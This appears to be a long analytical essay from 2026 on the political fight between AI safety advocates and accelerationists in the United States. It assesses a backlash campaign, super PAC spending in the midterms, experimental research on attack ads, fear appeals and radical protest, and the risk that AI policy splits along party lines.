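The White House joined in by reposting the Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX". Neither the slogan nor the word "hoax" addresses the question of what the Hugging Face attack showed. Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had also rejected new guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

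Congress reacted differently. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Soares' account of a meeting in Washington. Soares had arranged to see one representative, but about six members came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents. An observer whom Zvi quotes thought that senators of both parties understood the Hugging Face incident and wanted new laws. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Both the observer and Zvi welcomed the senators' alarm, but neither claims that the rest of Congress shared it. Polls that month also suggested that voters were paying more attention to AI, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in one of them.

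Zvi believes the attacks on safety advocates were having "diminishing returns". Johnston, who is on the same side, concluded that "in many ways, this effort is working". They may have been looking at different audiences, since the White House adopted the accelerationists' language but the senators at the hearing apparently did not.

### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston tried to measure the counter-campaign. With the help of AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting hostile claims about AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.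 All nine had circulated before, but they spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's call for outside evaluators explains the sudden interest in METR.

He traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with political or commercial ties. They included:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry links
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
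- Andreessen Horowitz, which helps to fund some of this advocacy
- the White House and the *All-In* podcast

He also found that people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who regard extinction warnings as hype for AI companies.

Johnston selected these accounts because they were spreading these attacks, which explains why all of them were doing it and limits what he can conclude. To show that industry ties were unusually common among them, he would need to compare them with other people who often post about AI policy, many of whom also work for companies, investors or campaign groups. A similar search for posts warning of extinction would no doubt turn up many employees of organisations that safety donors fund.

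The spikes are ambiguous too. The number of attacks A that an account posts in a day can be written as

A = s × N

where N is the number of its posts about AI and s is the share of them that attack safety advocates. Johnston's charts follow A. After 8 September everyone was posting more about AI, so A would have risen even if s had stayed the same. A rise in s would be stronger evidence that critics had changed their behaviour, but it could still come from many people reacting separately to the same news. Evidence of central direction would have to come from payments, shared drafts or unusually similar wording of the kind that Johnston reported in January.

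His results do show that several of the accounts belong openly to political organisations or to the firm that helps fund them, so their owners were clearly campaigning. It is less clear whether they were following a plan or simply agreed with one another and reposted what they liked. Johnston suggests that some tabloid articles "may have been planted", but this is a guess.

He is also a participant, as he runs a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct and that OpenAI has subpoenaed. He says that well-funded organisations are also promoting warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets.

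The safety side's funding raises a conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most important donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Accelerationists can therefore point out that some of the people paying for warnings about AI could profit if the rules favoured that company. Zvi replies that AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, which they would not do if they were seeking such rules. But Hubinger's public answer to Coxon shows that at least one senior Anthropic employee felt free to talk.

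### Election money

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the group raised over $125 million that year and had more than $70 million left at the start of 2026. It wanted Congress to replace differing state laws with one national framework for AI. Its main rival was Public First, a network that supports stricter safeguards and has ties to Anthropic, which gave it $20 million in February 2026. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, also spent money against candidates it considered too friendly to the industry.

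Leading the Future began well. It spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, all of whom won or reached a runoff. In May it promised a further $2 million for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that Trump had endorsed all three candidates and that two were already favourites. A group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its advertisements persuade no one.

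In its announcements, the group talks about innovation, beating China and protecting "workers, families, and communities", and it planned to reach voters through television, streaming, direct mail and text messages. It promised to spend millions to keep Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's AI safety law, out of Congress. But its advertisement against Bores attacked him over Palantir, where he used to work. That charge suited Democratic primary voters who dislike the company's government contracts, but it gave them no reason to oppose AI regulation.

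Bores lost the primary. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico election report, that the industry's money "buried" him. Kelsey Piper had reported earlier that the attacks were winning him support. Both accounts could be right, since an attack can make a little-known candidate famous and still lose him more votes than it wins. He also faced several strong opponents who might have beaten him anyway. His defeat probably warned other legislators that sponsoring an AI law could hurt them politically, but it is not evidence that voters rejected the law.

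Public First could also claim successes. One of its PACs spent more than $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who survived a challenge from the left in March. Both networks then largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reports in WIRED, TechCrunch and The New York Times, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, although dozens of its safer choices won. Its most expensive losing candidate was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who received over $2 million from one arm of the network and finished with 46.5% of the vote. Politico reports that Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, put $4.8 million into the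 same race. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana had each received more than $500,000 and won their primaries with the group's help. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September.

| Candidate | Group and reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D) | Public First: over $1.6 million in support | Won primary |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future: over $300,000 in support, in the primary | Won in November |
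| Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future: over $2 million in support | Lost in November |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future: over $500,000 in support | Lost in November |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future: over $500,000 in support; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost in November |
| Jimmy Gomez (D) | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against | Lost in November |

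These results are weak evidence about how voters received the accelerationists' message, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that was in doubt. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* lists five states, including South Carolina, where Democrats took Senate seats although Trump had won by double digits in 2024. Graham's defeat fits that pattern, so AI isn't needed to explain it. Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results* attributes the wave to anger at Trump's handling of the economy and at his war with Iran, which had sharply raised petrol prices. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, said his party had won on affordability.

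Gomez is the exception because he is a Democrat, so a national swing against Republicans does not explain his loss. Spending by Guardrails Alliance may have helped to defeat him, but younger, more populist candidates were also doing well against established Democrats that year, and one race isn't enough evidence to separate the two causes.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But the question combined the two subjects, and a voter worried about a nearby data centre may have no opinion on superintelligence. Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas had campaigned on unease about data centres in their states. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, which is better evidence that support for regulation can at least be safe for a candidate.

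The opposition to "Big Tech" did not match the split between safety advocates and accelerationists either. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and most of them lost. He had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace two months earlier, so voters who punished candidates for taking his money were not siding with safety advocates against an accelerationist.

A better test would compare similar districts with and without AI money, and separate advertisements about AI from those about other subjects. Even that would miss the effect that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of technology companies, considers most important. She believes Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of supporting AI safety or regulation at all. If it succeeded, there would be bills that legislators never introduced. Some legislators still spoke out after the election.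 Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey told technology executives to expect subpoenas.

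## Do hostile and frightening messages persuade people?

Unlike election results, experiments can show what a particular message did. Researchers have run many on attack advertising, frightening health warnings and disruptive protest, and a handful on AI. These experiments differ in whether they measured people sharing a message, changing their opinions because of it, acting on it, or thinking differently of whoever sent it. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest, so campaigners who count only views may mistake a failure for a success.

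### What do people share?

In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that these words helped messages spread mainly among people with the same ideology.

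Jason Burton and two colleagues challenged the result in 2021. They found that moral-emotional words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd measure, the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet. With so many tweets, almost any feature can appear to affect sharing.

References to political opponents seem to predict sharing far better than emotional or moral-emotional language does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of the post being shared.

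Hostile messages don't always spread best. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and Biden's withdrawal from the election eight days later. Hostility to the other side was normally the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became a much better one immediately after each event. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that joyful tweets drew 25.6% more retweets than neutral ones in a sample of about 244,000 tweets on COVID-19 science.

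All these researchers observed posts that people had chosen to write. People may save their harshest words for subjects that already excite their followers, so the figures don't show that adding an insult to a given post would make more people share it. No one appears to have repeated the analysis with terms from the AI dispute, such as "doomer".

### Why can a message spread widely and persuade few?

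Scott Alexander argued in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014) that stunts bring campaigners attention but also turn some natural supporters against them out of spite. His first example was PETA, an animal rights group that had offered to pay poor Detroit families' water bills if they gave up meat. The offer infuriated people, while hardly anyone had heard of Vegan Outreach, a more careful charity working for the same cause. Alexander argued that most people already dislike factory farming once they hear about the conditions, so campaigners have more trouble getting attention than getting agreement.

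He thought people share controversial stories because it shows which side they are on, which sharing a story that everyone condemns can't do. His main example was the police killings of two unarmed Black men in the United States in 2014. Of white Americans who expressed an opinion, 63% sided with Eric Garner, while 73% sided with the officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson. Garner died first, but his case became famous only after the argument over Brown had divided the country.

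Alexander also cites polls in which white people's confidence that their local police treated races equally rose from 35% to 52% during the controversy. He reads this as a backlash against the protesters. Polls taken before and after an event can't rule out other causes, and he concedes that people may have been comparing their own police with Ferguson's.

Alexander suggested that a meme could alternate between two hostile groups, much as the parasite Toxoplasma alternates between cats and animals such as rats. Toxoplasma changes a rat's behaviour so that a cat is more likely to eat it. In the case of a meme, members of one group insult the other, whose members repost the insult to show their friends how vile it is and add one of their own, which the first group reposts in turn. On this account, "doomer cult" and "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks" help each other to spread,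 even if neither persuades anybody. Writers have a reason to join in, because divisive posts can draw more readers. Posts about charity on Alexander's blog drew about 2,000 views each, and his most divisive ones about 16,000.

Like factory farming, AI is a leading issue for few Americans, even though most tell pollsters that they want humans to keep control of it. The Hugging Face attack also fits the theory, because its basic facts were not in dispute and most focus group participants had not heard of it. Jacob Coxon's resignation fits less well, because the sentence that made it famous insulted no one. Surprising news from an insider can apparently spread without antagonizing anyone.

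### What happens when candidates attack each other?

The largest body of experiments on hostile messages concerns elections. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007), in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, combined 111 studies that researchers had completed by mid-2006. They expressed each result as

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s

where M₁ is the average among people who saw a more negative campaign, M₀ the average among people who saw a less negative one, and s the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. They then gave larger studies more weight and corrected for unreliable measurements.

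| Outcome | Number of findings | Average effect of going negative (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the message | 21 | +0.35 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | +0.07 |
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 (could be zero) |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 (could be zero) |

These effects are small. A d of −0.21 means that in a random pair of people, one who saw the attack and one who did not, the person who saw it would like the attacker less about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the attack made no difference.

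The first row of the table helps explain why political consultants trust attacks. People remember them, and polls may show the target's popularity falling while the attacker's losses go unnoticed. Attackers appear to lose slightly more than their targets, but the two averages come from partly different studies. Only ten studies measured both, and their combined result is too uncertain to show who lost more. Lau and colleagues looked for circumstances in which attacks work better, but did not find any. Attacks worked no better even for challengers than for incumbents.

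Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* reports that later work has mostly confirmed these conclusions and that any damage to the target tends to fade quickly. It cites Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka, who found in 2018 that incivility lowers politicians' approval even among their own base. The Lab advises candidates not to go negative at all, which goes further than the evidence supports, since Lau and colleagues found no clear effect on votes in either direction.

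Another study on the Lab's list fits the AI dispute better because it involved more than two sides. Vincenzo Galasso and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election and a survey experiment about a fictional one. When one candidate attacked another, a third candidate who had stayed out of the quarrel gained the most. In the survey experiment, the attack did not hurt its target, and people saw the attacker as less cooperative and more extreme. If the AI dispute follows this pattern, a feud between safety advocates and accelerationists could benefit populists or AI ethicists, who have their own plans for the technology.

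Negative campaigns also slightly lowered people's trust in government (−0.07) and their sense that they can influence politics (−0.04). If hostility between the two AI camps had the same effect, it would favour the accelerationists, because safety advocates need people to believe that a government agency could supervise AI companies, while accelerationists already argue that it couldn't. However, the effects are too small to base a strategy on.

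Lau and colleagues accepted each study's own definition of "negative," so their averages combine criticism of an opponent's voting record with attacks on character. Much of what they counted as negative wouldn't count as combative here.

### Does fear change what people do?

Warnings of extinction are frightening even when they attack nobody. Most research on fear concerns health campaigns, which show smokers diseased lungs or tell parents what measles can do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 participants. They found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. That is larger than any effect found in the research on attack advertising, except the effect on memory.

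According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccine messages, fear seems to work better when a message recommends doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when it recommends a lasting change of habits. An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that fear changes behaviour as long as people believe they can avert the threat. If they don't, they may protect themselves from the fear instead by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

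Researchers still disagree about how often frightening messages persuade people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which sceptics say that such messages provoke defensiveness and succeed only in rare cases. Among health organisations, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Tannenbaum's team found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired, but individual messages sometimes backfire. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to illustrate the risks of skipping vaccination, the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

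Fear also changes what people think more readily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

A frightening message can persuade people more than a neutral one but less than a message about benefits. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the losses from failing to prevent it.

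AI safety advocates have difficulty finding something to ask of a frightened person. A smoker can quit and a parent can book an appointment, but nobody can avoid superintelligence through their own choices alone. Advocates can ask for a signature or a call to a legislator, which are at least one-time actions. But the caller has to believe that the call might matter, and a message that everyone will probably die makes that harder.

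### Extreme protest and the radical flank effect

Holly Elmore hoped that radical AI activists would make moderate ones look reasonable. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer worked on two sets of experiments that bear on this, and the results seem at first to conflict.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments in which participants read about milder or more extreme protests by movements that included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns. The extreme protests involved actions such as blocking highways and vandalising property. Three of the experiments were preregistered, meaning the team published its plans in advance. According to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part.

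Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. They thought the tactics were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less. In five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the cause itself. This resembles the spite that Alexander described, but random assignment rules out the other explanations that his polls could not.

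Research on blocked highways is weaker evidence about harsh words. An earlier version of the paper, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (2017), lists "inflammatory rhetoric" among extreme tactics, but the examples in the later abstract are physical acts. The earlier version also found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support.

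James Ozden, who studies protest movements, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that experimenters make everyone read about the protest. Outside the laboratory, radical acts get far more coverage than moderate ones. His point can be written as

total change in support = N × m

where N is the number of people a message reaches and m the average change in support per person. Suppose a restrained message reaches 10,000 people and wins over 5% of them, a gain of 500. A shocking one that reaches a million and wins over a net 0.1% gains 1,000. But if the shocking message loses a net 0.1%, its larger audience turns a small problem into the loss of 1,000 supporters. Ozden's objection therefore works only if m is above zero. The experiments leave this open where they compared extreme protest with milder protest, because both might be better or worse than no protest.

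*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Those who read about both supported the moderate group more, because it looked less radical by comparison. The climate experiment was preregistered.

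The two results are compatible. Extreme tactics hurt the group that uses them, while a more moderate group can gain from the contrast. The experiments only partly support Elmore's hope. She was counting on radical demands, such as a pause, to produce this effect, but it came from radical tactics and not from a radical agenda. Those tactics included property destruction and violence, which do harm that a survey about moderate groups does not measure.

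The participants also knew which group had done what. If voters instead lump all safety advocates together as "doomers", they may blame a moderate organisation for an extremist's words rather than see it as more reasonable by contrast. Accelerationists face the same problem when a successionist speaks cheerfully about extinction.

### What have tests of AI messages found?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people to test some AI ethicists' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. They showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harm or the benefits of AI. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harm, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

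This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in people's minds. But a survey of individuals can't test the institutional version of the distraction argument, which is that extinction takes up funding, expertise and regulators' time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt one step of that argument. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the talk.

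Extinction does badly when people have to choose between messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing from four random messages the one most and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. In its simplest form, the score that results from this method is

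score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

Jobs came first on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

The paper names no outside funder. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI risk), the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so the result went against their own experience. But it also supports the strategy they recommend, which is to begin with familiar harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover catastrophic harms.

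A message can score low and still work, because whenever people compare four messages, one must come last. Warnings of extinction can raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi found, and still rank below warnings about losing one's job. The claim that existential risk did worst in every group is also too strong, since the paper reports that it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This research predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, which may have made extinction seem less abstract.

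In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both whether people said a message would make them act and whether they did act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, with funding from the Italian Province of Bolzano. Some participants read nothing, while the others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about automation and AI by an invented politician. Participants could then choose one of three Change.org petitions, or none.

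The pessimistic speech warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from about 64%, and mostly changed the minds of people who had been optimistic. But it did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later, the speeches' effects on policy opinions had disappeared.

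The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but its results show this for the cheerful and balanced speeches, not for the alarming one. The results also complicate the advice to talk about jobs. Warnings about jobs persuaded people that politicians should act, but not that they should act themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a hint of this in their focus groups, where people who worried about their work rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

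Engagious, whose focus groups liked the story of the Hugging Face attack, used a script that combined several themes. The script started with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to the attack, and then discussed catastrophe and proposed rules. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so an advocate who wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that extinction is a risk. The firm also tested an optimistic script, but participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. The firm's summary omits who paid for the research and how many people took part.

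FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute is a non-profit that researches how to communicate social issues. According to its *Methods Supplement* (2026), 8,255 people took part in the project's interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. The project was mainly concerned with bias and social justice, so its advice may not suit a campaign about catastrophe.

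Competing priorities may be a bigger obstacle for such a campaign than disbelief. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26% of Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which 59% accepted. The most common reason, which 36% of the objectors mentioned, was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. Louder warnings might raise the priority of AI for these people, but it isn't clear that insulting accelerationists would.

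Messages that attack companies are the closest to what advocates of escalation want, but they have been tested the least. The poll that compared Senator Hawley's charge with the Pope's appeal could not isolate the effect of hostility. In the Engagious script, the complaint that AI companies don't take safety seriously was one part of a longer argument, so that test doesn't show what the complaint itself contributed.

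### How far do the findings carry over?

The central finding of the research on candidates, that attackers damage themselves as well as their targets, probably applies to anyone who wants the public's trust. But a candidate who becomes less popular may lose votes, whereas a campaigner can be disliked and still succeed if the policy becomes law. A group might even choose an unpopular messenger to attack its opponents while a respectable one negotiates. Leading the Future's network appears to have distanced itself from its insults by using accounts such as "Doomers are dumb", but this works only until someone exposes the connection.

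Safety advocates probably depend more on being liked and trusted than most campaigners do, because voters can't judge for themselves whether a future AI would escape human control, the way they can judge whether petrol has become expensive. They have to decide whose warning to believe. Accelerationists also ask for trust when they promise cures and new jobs, and the Engagious participants didn't readily give it.

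The health research is about dangers that doctors agree on and remedies within the patient's reach. Experts don't agree on the danger from AI, and individuals have no comparable remedy. The research is therefore better evidence for how to write a frightening message, which should include a clear and achievable request, than for how many people will respond. The protest research is about acts that inconvenience or harm people, so words alone may damage a cause less than those findings suggest.

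Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle most of this. One group would read a factual refutation of the opponents' claims about AI. Other groups would read the same text with an added attack that exposed the opponents' financial interests, explained their psychology, or denounced them as immoral, and a further group would read nothing. The researchers would do the same with an accelerationist argument. Participants could ignore the message or share it. The researchers would then record participants' views on specific policies, whether they signed a real petition, and what they thought of the speaker, the target and more moderate groups on the speaker's side. Some participants would also see a reply from the opponents, and everyone would answer the questions again two months later.

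Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, researchers need about

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each. For a d of 0.1 this is about 1,570 per group. Nine groups, four for each camp and one that reads nothing, would need roughly 14,000 people, not many more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.04 that Lau and colleagues estimated for actual votes would take about 9,800 per group, or 88,000 in all.

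## Does a fiercer fight split AI risk along party lines?

Most federal laws in the United States need votes from both parties, so safety advocates need supporters in both, not just a large number of them. AI risk could become partisan, as climate change did. Republicans and Democrats once held similar views on climate change, and few issues now divide them more.

### How an issue becomes partisan

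Few people have time to study the risks of AI, so many rely on elite cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about which position its supporters should take. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal students backed a harsh welfare programme if they had heard that Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed a generous one if they had heard that Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the policy on its content. Cues can also repel people, and some turn against a cause when a politician they dislike champions it, even if their own leaders have said nothing.

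Cues lead to sorting, in which people's opinions shift to match their party's. This can happen without changing overall support. Suppose half of each party's voters want a pause in AI development. If support rises to 70% in one party and falls to 30% in the other, half of all voters still want a pause, but the parties are now 40 points apart.

People can also sort themselves by changing party. Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers* cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which Americans living within 2 km of a data centre site were about six points more likely to support the Democrats than people further away. Six months earlier there had been no difference. Anger about data centres is a plausible cause, though these neighbourhoods may differ in other ways.

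Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, in which two parties' opinions on a question move apart, from affective polarisation, in which the parties' supporters grow to dislike each other more, whatever their opinions on policy. One can occur without the other. For example, neighbours who both want inspectors inside AI companies may still loathe each other's party. Combative messages could increase either kind. An insult aimed at accelerationists in general may convince some Republicans that the safety movement despises them, and they may then reject a rule they would have accepted from someone else. The Pentagon's slogan about Americanism and effective altruism appeals to the same party loyalties from the other side.

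Sorting also makes conflicts harder to calm. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) note that scholars of conflict have long treated sorting as a risk factor for destructive escalation. They are discussing the quarrel between AI ethicists and safety researchers, but their reasoning applies to parties too. When opinions cut across camps, there are more "surprising validators", people who can make one group's views understandable to another because their support for those views is unexpected. Steve Bannon can do this for AI safety because Republicans who would ignore a Democrat may listen to him. He would find it much harder if they came to see limits on AI as a Democratic cause.

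### What happened to climate change

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about 75% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought so, and by 2021 roughly 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans did.

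The parties also disagree about how much environment and climate policy matters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 66% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called it very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those who backed Republicans. Of the 16 topics in the survey, only investigations into Trump and his administration had a wider gap.

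A partisan split can begin without especially rude debate. In the autumn of 1997, President Clinton's administration campaigned for what became the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later compared news coverage with nearly 200 polls in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). Climate scepticism, even among Republicans, rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. A survey experiment with 3,000 people gave some support to the explanation that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. Fossil fuel companies also spent years promoting doubt, so this reaction was not the only cause. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, even a polite AI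 safety movement whose best-known champions were all Democrats could alienate Republicans.

Climate change is an imperfect comparison for AI. Republicans were at first more worried than Democrats about AI, whereas the two parties started out about equally worried about climate change. Climate policy threatened jobs in coal and oil regions that increasingly voted Republican, and it could raise the price of petrol for everyone. The leading AI companies are mostly in California, a Democratic state, though the data centres may be built in Republican towns. Many conservatives also have their own reasons to distrust AI, such as its effects on children and religious life.

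The objection about China is much the same for AI as it was for climate. Senators in 1997 would not accept emissions limits that exempted developing countries, and accelerationists now say that limits on American companies would let China take the lead.

### How the gap on AI opened

*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports Pew surveys in which, from 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. This was still true in April 2023, when the Rethink Priorities (2023) poll of 2,444 adults found about half of Americans in favour of a pause. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited.

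Democrats then continued to grow more worried about AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 63% of whom were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry rose ten points among Democrats and eleven among independents, which implies a smaller rise among Republicans.

The gaps between the parties were still narrow the following spring. In May 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that large majorities of both parties wanted regulation to put the public interest before innovation. Two weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that most Republicans and most Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly.

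In September the two parties looked further apart. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico on whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how serious people thought the risks were. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes the poll with the widest gap between the parties, conducted by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

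| Date of interviews | Who took part | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US adults (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters (Fox News) | Put protecting the public before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults (YouGov) | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
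| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, by 2024 vote (Public First) | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | US adults (YouGov) | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| September 2026 | US adults (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Autumn 2026 | Registered voters, by preferred party (Pew Research Center) | AI is very important to my midterm vote | 54% | 34% | 20 |

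Some of the smaller gaps could be chance. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is about

m = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in each group. With 400 supporters of each party and shares near a half, m is about seven points. Gaps of five or six points in the spring may therefore mean nothing, while gaps above 20 points almost certainly reflect a real difference.

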